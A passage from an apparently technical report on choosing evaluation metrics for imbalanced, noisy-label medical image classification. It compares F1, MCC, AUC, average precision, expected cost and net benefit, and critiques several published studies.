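The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1. In the first confusion matrix in this report's opening section, with 80 true positives, 45 false positives, 20 false negatives and 855 true negatives, F1 is 0.71 and MCC is 0.68. If "healthy" were the positive class, F1 would be 0.96 and MCC would still be 0.68. F1 changes because it leaves out the true negatives, and swapping the classes changes which cases those are.

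Random decisions have an expected MCC of about 0. Their F1 depends on how many cases are flagged. Flagging every case at prevalence π gives an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), which is 0.18 at 10% prevalence. Both measures fall as prevalence falls. For the model in the first table, going from 20% to 1% prevalence lowers F1 from 0.80 to 0.24 and MCC from 0.75 to 0.32.

Recommendations on these measures differ. Klontzas and colleagues strongly recommend F1 over accuracy when fewer than 40% of patients have the disease. Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, argue that MCC should be the standard metric. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, applied two tests to 32 measures, and only F1 failed both. The first test is whether a model with the correct probabilities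 gets the best expected score. The second is whether the measure either describes statistical performance alone or accounts properly for the consequences of errors. F1 and MCC, like accuracy, also can't distinguish poor ranking from a misplaced threshold.

### A tie on Clothing1M

Zhou, Ge and Wu (2021) argued in *Friends and Foes in Learning from Noisy Labels* that research on noisy labels should replace accuracy with mean average precision (mAP), at least when the test classes differ in size. Their evidence comes from Clothing1M, whose test set has 14 categories of unequal size. They compared AugDesc, the leading method on this dataset at the time, with their own F&F, which runs DivideMix, then drops uncertain examples and corrects labels.

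| Model taken from | AugDesc accuracy | F&F accuracy | AugDesc mAP | F&F mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch with best validation accuracy | 74.93% | 74.92% | 73.25% | 75.22% |
| Last epoch | 75.18% | 74.89% | 72.92% | 75.31% |

In the first row, AugDesc and F&F tie on accuracy but differ by two points on mAP. To find out why, Zhou and colleagues sorted the categories from smallest to largest and kept a running total of how many more images AugDesc got right than F&F. The total was negative through the smaller categories and positive through the larger ones, so AugDesc's gains on large classes offset its losses on small ones.

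The running total is better evidence for this than the mAP gap. Because mAP is computed from rankings and accuracy from decisions, some of the two points could come from better ordering within large classes. Balanced accuracy would have tested the explanation directly, but the paper doesn't report it. The paper also gives no standard deviations for the Clothing1M figures, and F&F is its authors' own method.

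Zhou and colleagues justify mAP by saying that class imbalance does not affect it, which is half right. A large class can't dominate the mean, because every class has the same weight. But each class's average precision is calculated from precision, which depends on how common that class is in the test set. In the seven-image example, doubling the healthy images changed average precision even though the model stayed the same. This doesn't undermine the comparison of AugDesc with F&F, since both were tested on the same images, but comparing an mAP from Clothing1M with one from a balanced test set would not be meaningful.

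### The argument for precision-recall curves

Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that people misread ROC curves when negatives greatly outnumber positives. With 10,000 negatives, a false positive rate of 16% means 1,600 false positives, even though the rate looks tolerable.

They simulated two classifiers that AUC can't distinguish, because both score 0.8. One ranks many positives at the very top ("good early retrieval") and the other doesn't. With 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, the weaker one finds half the positives with 160 false alarms, a precision of 76%. With 10,000 negatives, its precision at the same point on the ROC curve falls to 24%. The score distributions they chose imply that the better one would reach 44% at the same recall, and that average precision would be about 0.51 for the better classifier and 0.23 for the weaker one.

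They then tested five programs that search genomes for microRNA genes, which code for small regulatory molecules. One test set had 111 positives and 13,444 negatives, so a random ranking would have an average precision of 0.008.

| Program | AUC | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| RNAmicro | 0.886 | 0.054 |
| MiRFinder | 0.772 | 0.106 |
| ProMiR | 0.711 | 0.035 |
| miPred | 0.707 | 0.024 |
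| RNAfold | 0.706 | 0.015 |

RNAmicro has by far the highest AUC, but MiRFinder's area under the precision-recall curve is twice RNAmicro's. A laboratory that can check only the top candidates would probably do better with MiRFinder.

Average precision also ranks the better model higher for the clinic in the previous section that could follow up only about 500 false alarms. At 1% prevalence, model D has an average precision of 0.094 and model E has 0.042, although E has the higher AUC.

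### The argument against

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, deny that imbalance is a reason to prefer the precision-recall area. They rewrite both areas as averages over the scores t of the positive cases:

AUC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / share of all cases scoring above t]

FPR(t) is the false positive rate at threshold t. Both formulas penalise false positives that outrank a positive. The second divides the penalty by the share of cases the model flags at that threshold, so a false positive lowers its value most near the top of the ranking, where the model has flagged few cases.

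McDermott and colleagues define a "mistake" as a negative ranked immediately above a positive, which is corrected by swapping the two. The seven images contain two mistakes, at ranks 2–3 and 4–5. Correcting either one raises AUC from 0.75 to 0.83. Average precision rises from 0.756 to 0.867 if the higher mistake is corrected and to 0.806 if the lower one is. McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that every such correction raises AUC by the same amount, while correcting the higher-scoring mistake always raises the area under the precision-recall curve more.

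The first half of this claim is exact. The second half, that correcting a mistake higher in the ranking gains more, has exceptions, at least for average precision. Swapping a positive at rank k + 1 with a negative at rank k raises average precision by j/(k(k + 1)) divided by the number of positives, where j counts the positives down to and including the one that moves. In a ranking of six negatives, six positives, one negative and one positive, in that order, swapping the last two items gains 1/26 before the division, while swapping the sixth and seventh gains 1/42. Correcting a higher mistake does tend to gain more, but the gain also depends on how many positives are ranked above it.

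They worry mainly about fairness. If a disease is more common in one group of patients, that group tends to fill the top of the ranking, and improvements at the top count most. They prove that, if a model is calibrated for the group where the disease is rarer, and the disease is rare enough in that group, the single most valuable correction is almost certainly in the other group.

To test whether this matters in practice, they simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1% and an AUC of about 0.85. One procedure repeatedly corrected whichever mistake most improved the chosen metric. The other drew 15 shuffles, each moving scores by up to three places, and kept the best. Selecting by AUC improved both groups about equally. Selecting by precision-recall area favoured the 5% group, and with shuffling, the AUC of the 1% group fell. Each group had only 200 members in the first procedure and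 100 in the second, so the 1% group had about two positives and one positive respectively. The simulation therefore demonstrates the mechanism but gives little indication of how large the effect usually is.

The evidence from real data is weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained boosted decision trees on four public datasets (income, reoffending, law school and hospital records), grouping people by sex or race. They measured whether models with a higher overall AUC or precision-recall area also had a larger AUC gap in favour of the higher-prevalence group. Where the groups had similar prevalence, the results were mixed. Where prevalence differed more, a high precision-recall area was associated with larger gaps than a high AUC was, and this effect grew with the difference in prevalence across the eight combinations of dataset and grouping (rank correlation 0.905). None of the prevalence differences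 came near the fivefold ratio in the simulation.

They also searched 1.5 million papers and found 424 that call the area under the precision-recall curve better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it.

### What each curve is for

Later publications still disagree about AUC. Van Calster and colleagues reject the claim that it is misleading and object that average precision ignores true negatives, which matter in medicine because they are the healthy people spared treatment. Klontzas and colleagues hold that AUC can look misleadingly high at low prevalence. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) calls it potentially deceptive for the same reason, and *VAE-Inf* (2026) cites Saito and Rehmsmeier to support its preference. These later objections to AUC repeat Saito and Rehmsmeier's 2015 argument and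 do not address McDermott and colleagues' formulas.

Much of the disagreement over ROC and precision-recall curves comes from their different purposes. The ROC curve measures how well a model separates positives from negatives, whatever their proportions, while the precision-recall curve shows what fraction of the model's alarms are real when it finds a given share of the positives in a particular population. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, show that one point on a simulated ROC curve corresponds to a precision of 0.87 with nine negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99. Anyone who knows the prevalence can work out the precision from the ROC curve, but not from the AUC alone.

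It is hard to correct average precision for prevalence after testing. Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting a random classifier's score, dividing by it, and rescaling between it and 1, but none of these worked because the effect of prevalence depends on the shape of the model's curve. *Precision-recall-gain* curves rescale both axes to allow for prevalence, but *meval* (2025) reports a previously undescribed problem in how the original method calculates the area under them. It is safer to test at a realistic prevalence. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025), on predicting missing connections in networks, warns that comparing methods on a balanced test set can lead to wrong conclusions about imbalanced data.

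McDermott and colleagues' recommendation of AUC seems right for comparing training methods with no particular clinic in mind, with partial AUC where only low false positive rates matter. Average precision suits tasks such as choosing a few molecules for expensive experiments, where false positives near the top of the ranking do the most harm, though it still averages over every level of recall. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both metrics for users who must cap the share of false alarms among their detections, and instead measures the recall achievable under such caps.

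Average precision, like AUC, doesn't reveal a bad threshold. *Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction* tested models that predict HER2 status, which guides treatment, from tissue slides. About 21% of the slides were positive. AUC was 0.71–0.74, and the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.41–0.45, about twice the score of random guessing. But at the default threshold, the models found only 7–8% of the positives.

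### Precision and F1 on noisy test labels

Precision keeps part of AUC's immunity to class-conditional noise in the test labels. With flip rates ρ₊ for positives and ρ₋ for negatives, the line that links clean and noisy probabilities also links true and measured precision:

measured precision = ρ₋ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) × true precision.

The line relating measured precision to true precision is the same for every model, so the model with the higher true precision also has the higher measured precision, apart from sampling error. But measured precision can be far from the true value, and recovering the true value requires both flip rates. Noise can also reverse the order of two models on recall, as the previous section showed, so comparisons based on precision-recall curves or F1, which both depend on recall, can be wrong.

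The confusion matrix above covers 1,000 images, 100 of them diseased. Flipping 20% of the labels in each class leaves 260 images labeled "diseased". Of the 125 images the model flags, 73 have that label.

| | F1, correct labels | F1, noisy labels | Balanced accuracy, correct labels | Balanced accuracy, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.875 | 0.605 |
| Flagging everyone | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

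On the noisy labels, a rule that ignores the image beats a good model on F1. Balanced accuracy keeps them in the right order.

If the flip rates are known, the true counts can be recovered. The number of diseased images is (73 − 0.2 × 125)/0.6 = 80 among those flagged and (260 − 0.2 × 1,000)/0.6 = 100 in the whole test set, which gives the correct F1 of 0.71. However, the result is sensitive to small errors in the estimated noise rate. An estimate of 18% instead of the true 20% gives an F1 of 0.63, and an estimate of 22% gives an impossible recall of 114%.

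Label noise doesn't shrink every model's average precision by the same factor either. At 10% prevalence with the same noise, model D's average precision falls from 0.48 to 0.38, while model E's rises from 0.32 to 0.34 and a random ranking's rises from 0.10 to 0.26. The exception is noise that only turns positives into negatives, as when software misses findings in a report. If it misses them at random, the remaining positive labels are a random sample of the true ones, so recall stays the same on average and every model's average precision is multiplied by 1 − ρ₊. If it mainly misses subtle findings, the overall flip rate isn't enough to correct the score.

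## When one kind of error costs more than the other

A missed melanoma can kill, while a false alarm usually leads to a biopsy that finds nothing. Accuracy, AUC and F1 ignore this difference. *Expected cost* includes it by giving each kind of error a price and averaging the total over all test cases:

cost = (C_FN × misses + C_FP × false alarms) / number of cases,

where C_FN is the price of a miss (a false negative) and C_FP the price of a false alarm. Doubling both prices doubles every model's cost without changing their order, so it is enough to price a false alarm at 1 and a miss at r false alarms.

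When r = 1, expected cost equals the error rate, which is one minus accuracy. Balanced accuracy ranks models in the same order as expected cost when r equals the ratio of healthy to diseased cases, which is 19 at 5% prevalence and 1 on a balanced test set.

The table weights each kind of error made by the three invented models from the section on rare classes. Their test set had 20,000 images, 1,000 of which showed disease.

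| | Misses | False alarms | Cost at r = 1 | Cost at r = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 200 | 950 | 0.058 | 0.25 |
| Model B, always "healthy" | 1,000 | 0 | 0.050 | 1.00 |
| Model C | 800 | 95 | 0.045 | 0.80 |
| Flagging everyone | 0 | 19,000 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Model C, the most accurate, has the lowest weighted error when a miss and a false alarm count equally (r = 1). Once a miss counts more than about 1.4 false alarms, model A has the lowest weighted error of the four, until r reaches 90, where flagging everyone gives a lower one.

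### From a price to a threshold

A price also determines the best threshold. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from the rule that a decision should have the lowest expected cost given the probabilities. The section on thresholds applied this rule to a miss that does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, which gave a threshold of 1/21, or 0.048. For any price r, the same comparison shows that flagging a case with probability p of disease is cheaper when

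p > 1/(1 + r).

The threshold is 0.5 at r = 1 and 0.10 at r = 9.

Correct decisions can also have costs, since even a patient whose cancer is found needs treatment. Elkan's general formula allows for this:

threshold = (C_FP − C_TN) / (C_FP − C_TN + C_FN − C_TP),

where C_TN and C_TP are the costs of correctly clearing a healthy person and correctly flagging a diseased one. Suppose a missed cancer does 30 units of harm, a cancer found in time still does 10, a needless biopsy does 1 and a correct all-clear does none. The price of a miss is then 20, not 30, because 10 of the 30 units would have occurred anyway.

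Elkan warns that people often measure the costs in such a table from different baselines. His example is a credit dataset that assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a defaulter, 1 to refusing a good customer, and 0 to correct decisions. Refusing a loan neither gains nor loses the bank money, so refusing a good customer should cost the same as refusing a defaulter. The table overstates the cost of every good customer by 1, whatever the bank decides, so the best threshold and the ranking of models on one set of customers are still correct. The error affects only comparisons between sets with different shares of good customers. The same caution applies to comparing a model's expected cost at two hospitals.

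At a low threshold, a model with wrong probabilities can have higher accuracy than one with correct probabilities. The 1,000 cases in the section on thresholds fell into five groups, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.30, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95. At r = 9, a model with the correct probabilities flags every group except the first, with an accuracy of 83.5% and a cost of 0.41. A model that assigns 0.05 to the 0.30 group misses 30 more patients. Its accuracy is higher, at 87.5%, but so is its cost, at 0.61. Van Calster and colleagues find that every classification measure they reviewed can score wrong probabilities above correct ones when the threshold is neither 0.5 nor the prevalence.

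### When the alternatives differ in danger

With several diseases, a single cost for a miss is too crude. Elkan's rule still applies. The best decision is the one with the lowest expected cost, calculated by multiplying the decision's cost under each true class by that class's probability and adding the products.

*Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) shows how reporting only a model's most likely label can hide serious risks. In its hypothetical example, a patient with chest discomfort has a 52% chance of a gastro-oesophageal disease such as reflux and an 18% chance of muscle pain, each with a 0.1% risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days. The patient also has an 18% chance of acute coronary syndrome, with a 15% risk of those outcomes, an 8% chance of pulmonary embolism, with a 10% risk, and a 4% chance of aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery), with a 50%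 risk. Weighting the risks by the probabilities gives an overall risk of 5.6%, more than fifty times the risk attached to the most likely diagnosis. Aortic dissection accounts for over a third of that overall risk, although it is the least likely diagnosis.

If this patient does have reflux, an accuracy score counts the label "reflux" as fully correct, even though the label gives the doctor no reason to order a scan. The calculation assumes that patients with the same disease face the same risk, whatever else the doctor knows about them. Humpherys and Jones show that the calculation can do worse than a well-chosen label when that assumption fails.

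### Net benefit and decision curves

Few doctors think in terms of r, but many can say how many biopsies they would do to find one cancer. *Decision curve analysis* (2006), by Vickers and Elkin, builds a measure on that answer. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies per cancer accepts nine needless ones for each useful one, so the threshold t is 10% and r is 9. *Net benefit* counts the patients found and subtracts the false alarms at that exchange rate:

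net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t).

*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical study of 100 men with raised levels of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. A new marker flags 72 of the men, including 22 of the 25 who have high-grade cancer. At a threshold of 10%, using the marker has a net benefit of 0.22 − 0.50/9 = 16.4%, equivalent to finding 164 cancers per 1,000 men with no needless biopsies. Biopsying everyone has a net benefit of 0.25 − 0.75/9 = 16.7%, so using the marker is slightly worse than biopsying everyone.

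| Threshold | False alarms worth one cancer found | Biopsy all | Biopsy if the marker is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 21.1% | 19.4% |
| 10% | 9 | 16.7% | 16.4% |
| 20% | 4 | 6.3% | 9.5% |

Biopsying nobody has a net benefit of zero. The marker becomes the best choice at a threshold of about 11%, which can't be determined from the marker's sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 33% alone.

Net benefit equals prevalence minus (expected cost / r), so on one test set with r fixed, the two measures rank the same decisions identically. A *decision curve* plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside the lines for treating everyone and treating nobody. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) defines *clinical utility* as the model's net benefit minus that of the better of those two lines. A model counts as "clinically harmful" if its clinical utility is negative at any threshold.

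The curve uses each threshold both to classify a model's predicted probabilities and to set the exchange rate, so it penalises wrong probabilities, unlike AUC. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) imagine dividing every predicted risk by ten. A man with a 40% risk would then be told it is 4% and decline the biopsy.

Label noise can do similar damage. If a model learns the 1,000 cases above from labels with 20% symmetric noise, its lowest score is 0.23, so at a threshold of 20% it flags everyone, with a net benefit of 0.119. A model with the clean probabilities has the same AUC but a net benefit of 0.231. On a decision curve, the noisy model's line is the same as the "treat everyone" line at every threshold up to 23%.

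The 2019 guide also advises choosing the option with the highest net benefit, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. That makes sense for a clinic that has to choose now. But uncertainty matters to a researcher comparing training methods, who needs to know whether the ranking would hold on a second test set or after another training run.

Van Calster and colleagues prefer net benefit to partial AUC and other measures that set a minimum sensitivity. Under a rule such as "find at least 90% of cancers", the number of false alarms accepted per cancer depends on prevalence and the model's specificity, so it differs between models.

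### Risk-based evaluation of medical devices

The EU's Medical Device Regulation and ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, which resembles expected cost. Haimerl and Reich (2025), in *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices*, argue that developers should evaluate classifiers the same way. They examined 30 medical papers on two-class problems from the year up to November 2022, and only one, on predicting acute coronary syndrome, took the cost of errors into account. The others relied on the measures described in the previous sections, though the sample is small and now old.

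Their measure, expected risk, is the total cost of a model's errors at the prevalence of the intended population. They divide it by the cost of flagging every healthy person, which gives

false positive rate + c × miss rate, with c = r × (number diseased / number healthy).

At c = 1, this measure ranks models in the same order as balanced accuracy. They also rescale it to run from 0 to 1 and call the result "weighted balanced accuracy". The last step of their published derivation swaps sensitivity and specificity, so anyone who copies the final formula would give the heavier weight to the wrong one.

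Haimerl and Reich state in their abstract that ignoring costs can raise risk by up to 196%. They calculated this figure from invented error curves, not from a trained model. At threshold s, the false positive rate is (1 − s) × exp(−s²/σ) and the miss rate is s × exp(−(1 − s)²/σ), where a smaller σ means a better classifier. They chose the threshold that was best at c = 1, then calculated the expected risk at c = 10.

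| Classifier | Risk at the threshold chosen for c = 1 | Risk at the best threshold for c = 10 | Flagging everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (σ = 0.1) | 0.45 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Weak (σ = 0.4) | 2.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The 196% figure is for the weak classifier. At its best threshold, 0.04, it flags 96% of healthy people, so the comparison is between using a poor model and using almost no model. The strong classifier, whose risk roughly doubles with an unsuitable threshold, is a better illustration. For values of c between 0.5 and 2, the increase stayed below 12% in all their examples, so a rough estimate of c is often good enough.

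Haimerl and Reich acknowledge that the costs are hard to determine and that they left out the costs of correct decisions. They also distinguish an error from the harm that may follow it. A missed cancer does less harm if a second test will probably catch it, so r should depend on what happens after the model's decision. ISO has issued guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine-learning devices, including the evaluation of trained models, but the guidance does not change the standard's requirements.

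### Five training methods with a price on misses

In *Risk-Aware Robust Learning*, Pereira and Cordeiro (2026) used expected cost to evaluate methods for noisy labels. They reduced two of the medical datasets described earlier to two classes, malignant and benign. In DermaMNIST, the malignant class combines melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis (a precancerous patch of skin), and the benign class combines the other four original classes. In PathMNIST, the malignant class combines tumour tissue and the connective tissue around it. The DermaMNIST test set has 392 malignant images out of 2,005, and the PathMNIST test set has 1,654 out of 7,180.

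They flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the training labels at random, left the validation and test labels alone, and trained the same type of network for 200 epochs with each of five methods:

- plain training;
- a loss filter, which is DivideMix's sorting step used on its own;
- Co-teaching;
- DivideMix;
- UNICON, which extends DivideMix by selecting examples evenly across classes and by training the network to represent altered copies of an image alike.

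They ran each method with the ordinary loss and with a cost-weighted loss, which gives images labelled "malignant" a weight of 20. To evaluate the models, they counted a miss as 20 false alarms. The table gives the resulting costs, recomputed from their reported sensitivities and specificities. In each cell, the first number is for the ordinary loss and the second is for the weighted loss.

| Method | Derma, 0% noise | Derma, 20% | Derma, 40% | Path, 0% noise | Path, 20% | Path, 40% |
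|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 1.24 → 0.77 | 1.41 → 1.80 | 1.04 → 1.83 | 0.84 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 1.34 | 0.92 → 1.27 |
| Loss filter | 1.09 → 0.90 | 1.18 → 1.28 | 1.27 → 1.57 | 0.83 → 0.80 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 1.06 → 0.85 |
| Co-teaching | 1.08 → 0.96 | 1.61 → 1.06 | 2.09 → 0.69 | 0.74 → 0.78 | 0.69 → 0.67 | 1.07 → 0.77 |
| DivideMix | 1.18 → 0.48 | 1.36 → 1.41 | 0.51 → 1.64 | 0.82 → 0.59 | 0.82 → 1.85 | 1.29 → 1.47 |
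| UNICON | 1.18 → 0.48 | 1.36 → 0.56 | 0.49 → 0.47 | 0.83 → 0.59 | 1.27 → 0.53 | 1.29 → 0.73 |
| Flagging everyone | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The paper does not include the last row, which shows the cost of flagging every patient without using the image. Only 16 of the 60 results cost less than that. With clean labels and the ordinary loss, no method beat this rule on DermaMNIST, and only Co-teaching beat it on PathMNIST.

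Poor thresholds are probably the main reason for the high costs on clean labels. When a missed positive costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.048, but Pereira and Cordeiro report no results with an adjusted threshold. Plain training on clean DermaMNIST labels had an AUC of 0.897. If the scores of the two classes followed bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would reduce the cost from 1.24 to about 0.55, close to the best result in that column. For Co-teaching at 40% noise, with an AUC of 0.734, the same estimate gives a cost of 0.78, barely better than flagging everyone. Adjusting the threshold there would remove most of the excess cost, but the model would still be of little use at this cost ratio.

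### Lower cost from a worse model

Plain training on DermaMNIST became cheaper when 40% of its labels were wrong:

| | Clean labels | 40% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 114 | 59 |
| False alarms | 204 | 910 |
| Error rate | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| AUC | 0.897 | 0.688 |
| Cost at r = 20 | 1.24 | 1.04 |

The model trained on noisy labels found 55 more malignant lesions than the model trained on clean labels and raised 706 more false alarms. If one missed malignancy counts as much as 20 false alarms, the extra detections offset 1,100 false alarms, so the cost falls. At any weight below about 13, the model trained on clean labels has the lower cost. The noisy model has mostly moved towards flagging everyone, which would give a cost of 0.80. Pereira and Cordeiro recognise this problem and advise reading the cost together with the counts of misses and false alarms.

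They attribute the collapse to DermaMNIST's small training set, which has 7,007 images against PathMNIST's 89,996. That may partly explain the collapse, but it doesn't explain why the model flagged too many images as malignant. Symmetric noise leaves 0.5 as the right threshold for accuracy, and about 44% of the noisy training labels were "malignant", yet the model flagged 62% of the test images. They report no repeat runs, so another run might have flagged too few.

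### Four measures, two winners

The DermaMNIST results at 40% noise also show how much the choice of measure can matter. The comparison below includes Co-teaching and DivideMix, both with the ordinary loss, and the two rules that ignore the image.

| | Co-teaching | DivideMix | Calling everything benign | Flagging everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 193 | 8 | 392 | 0 |
| False alarms | 334 | 853 | 0 | 1,613 |
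| Accuracy | 73.7% | 57.1% | 80.4% | 19.6% |
| AUC | 0.734 | 0.690 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.650 | 0.725 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cost at r = 20 | 2.09 | 0.51 | 3.91 | 0.80 |

Co-teaching has higher accuracy and AUC, while DivideMix has higher balanced accuracy and lower cost. A classifier that labels every case benign is more accurate than either. The two methods have equal cost when a miss counts as much as 2.8 false alarms. Accuracy counts a miss as equal to one false alarm, and balanced accuracy counts it as equal to 4.1 on this test set, so the two metrics rank the methods differently.

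The AUC result is less certain than the others. DivideMix has a sensitivity of 0.980 and a specificity of 0.471, and a ROC curve of the usual outward-bending shape through that point has an area of at least 0.725, its balanced accuracy. An AUC of 0.690 is possible only if, among the images DivideMix flagged, malignant ones tended to score lower than benign ones. More likely, the AUC and the decisions came from different outputs or epochs, in which case the two methods may have nearly the same AUC. The disagreement between accuracy and cost does not depend on the AUC, since both are calculated from the same counts.

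### What the weighted loss did

Pereira and Cordeiro conclude that cost-weighted training significantly reduces clinical risk under label noise. Their table supports this for UNICON, and for Co-teaching except on clean PathMNIST labels. Across all methods, the weighted loss lowered the cost in 8 of 10 comparisons with clean labels but only 9 of 20 with noisy ones.

In theory, weighting malignant labels by 20 and benign labels by 1 has the same effect as flagging every image whose noisy probability of malignancy exceeds 1/21. As the section on thresholds showed, a network that learned that probability exactly from labels with 20% symmetric noise would then flag every image. If a missed malignancy counts as much as 20 false alarms, the right weight by the earlier threshold formula is only about 3.4 at 20% noise and 1.4 at 40%. Weighted Co-teaching on PathMNIST at 40% noise behaved much as this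 predicts. It flagged 97% of malignant and 81% of benign images, and its total error, counted the same way, was about the same as if it had flagged every image.

With the weighted loss at 20% noise, the sensitivity of plain training on DermaMNIST fell from 0.686 to 0.599. The network had probably memorised most of its labels after 200 epochs, and once a network fits every label, little loss remains for the weights to scale.

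Several of the reported numbers are also unreliable:

- The paper gives weighted UNICON an average cost of 2.00 on PathMNIST, but its sensitivities and specificities give 0.62. The headline average over both datasets, 1.25, should therefore be 0.56. The reduction from plain training is 47%, not the stated 57%.
- DivideMix and UNICON have identical values on all five measures, to three decimals, on DermaMNIST at 0% and 20% noise and on PathMNIST at 40%. Their weighted versions match on both datasets at 0%. Two different methods would hardly do this by chance, so at least one set of results may be a copy.
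- For weighted UNICON on PathMNIST at 20% noise, the table lists a balanced accuracy of 0.757, but the sensitivity and specificity beside it average 0.784.

Symmetric and asymmetric noise can differ even with only two classes, because each class can have its own flip rate, but the paper also states that they are the same. The experiments therefore never include the noise that shifts the threshold for accuracy, which is a serious gap in a study of the balance between misses and false alarms. The DermaMNIST averages follow from the table, and the reversal above needs only one pair of rows at one noise level. The reversal shows that the measures can disagree, but it is weak evidence about which method is safer.

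### Expected cost on noisy test labels

Pereira and Cordeiro kept their test labels clean, and expected cost depends heavily on that. Suppose a model flags a healthy patient. If the label is correct, the false alarm adds 1 to the measured cost. If the label wrongly says "diseased", flagging the patient appears to avoid a miss and saves r. With a share ρ₋ of healthy patients mislabelled, the average effect of a false alarm on the measured cost is

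(1 − ρ₋) − r × ρ₋,

which is negative when ρ₋ exceeds 1/(1 + r). At r = 20, it takes only 5% of healthy patients with the wrong label for false alarms to improve a model's score.

With 20% of the test labels flipped at random, model A from the first table has a measured cost of 3.82, while flagging everyone has a cost of 0.77. On correct labels the costs are 0.25 and 0.95, so the noise reverses the ranking. If the flip rates are known, giving misses a lower weight restores the correct ranking. Apart from sampling error, a weight of 3.4 on these noisy labels ranks models as a weight of 20 does on clean ones. But this correction is very sensitive to small errors in the estimated noise rate. A developer who estimates the noise at 18% would in effect be using a clean-label weight of 56, and one who estimates it at 22% would be using a weight of 12. Net benefit has the same weakness, because it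 is the same calculation in different units.

### Who sets the price

Pereira and Cordeiro chose 20 as a representative ratio for screening for serious disease and note that no agreed ratio exists. Doctors can usually give a range. A urologist quoted in a 2016 paper by Vickers and colleagues would do about ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer, and knows colleagues who would act at a risk of 6% or 7%. He rules out thresholds below 5%, partly because biopsy causes an infection in about 4% of men, and can't imagine many patients refusing one at a risk above 20%. Thresholds from 5% to 20% imply that missing a cancer is between 19 and 4 times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy. For ovarian tumours, Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians in different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40% for advanced surgery, which correspond to ratios from 19 down to 1.5.

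Device makers may follow a coarser procedure. The standards let a panel of experts sort harms into severity levels, often a factor of ten apart, as Wiggerthale, Haimerl and Reich (2026) explain in *Normalized risk-based evaluation of machine learning–based classification models*. They also object that average cost has no fixed scale and changes with the class mix, which makes results from different studies hard to compare. Their normalised measure puts scores between 0 and 1, but someone still has to choose the severities.

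The obvious objection to expected cost is that the price is subjective. But a researcher who reports accuracy has also chosen a price, r = 1, and it is one that few doctors would defend for cancer. A better answer to the objection is to report the cost at several prices, next to the two rules that ignore the image. For the DermaMNIST models at 40% noise, this gives:

| Price of a miss, in false alarms | Calling everything benign | Co-teaching | DivideMix | Flagging everyone |
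|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 3.91 | 2.09 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 19.55 | 9.79 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

Each model in the table has the lowest total cost at some relative cost of the two errors. DivideMix has the lowest from about 2.8 to 95, which covers the urologist's whole range, while Co-teaching has the lowest only between about 1.7 and 2.8. The table holds each model's decisions fixed. A decision curve would also vary the thresholds, but it requires the models' scores, whereas the table needs only published counts.

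Researchers have to choose the range of thresholds based on the clinical problem, before anyone looks at the results. The 2019 guide by Vickers and colleagues describes researchers who instead find that their model performs best at thresholds of 30–40% and then recommend that patients use those thresholds.

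## How the test set and the choice of checkpoint distort the result

Expected cost, like every metric in the previous sections, is calculated from counts that depend on the test images, the labels people gave them and the checkpoint evaluated. A small test set, a few wrong test labels or a favorable choice of checkpoint can distort accuracy, and usually distorts metrics that depend on a rare class much more.

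### How many positives a test set needs

Suppose a test set has 400 images, 20 of them diseased. A model identifies 16 of the 20 and correctly classifies 361 of the 380 healthy ones, so its sensitivity is 80% and its accuracy is 94.3%. A 95% *confidence interval* is calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated test sets. The interval is 91.5% to 96.1% for accuracy and 58% to 92% for sensitivity, which is wide enough to include both poor and very good performance.

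These are *Wilson intervals*. For k successes in n cases, with z = 1.96,

centre = (k + z²/2) / (n + z²)

half-width = z / (n + z²) × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4).

The simpler textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 0.62 to 0.98 here. When a model finds none of the positives, this interval shrinks to a single point, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. Estimating a sensitivity of 0.80 to within 5 percentage points takes about 246 positives, or about 4,900 images at 5% prevalence.

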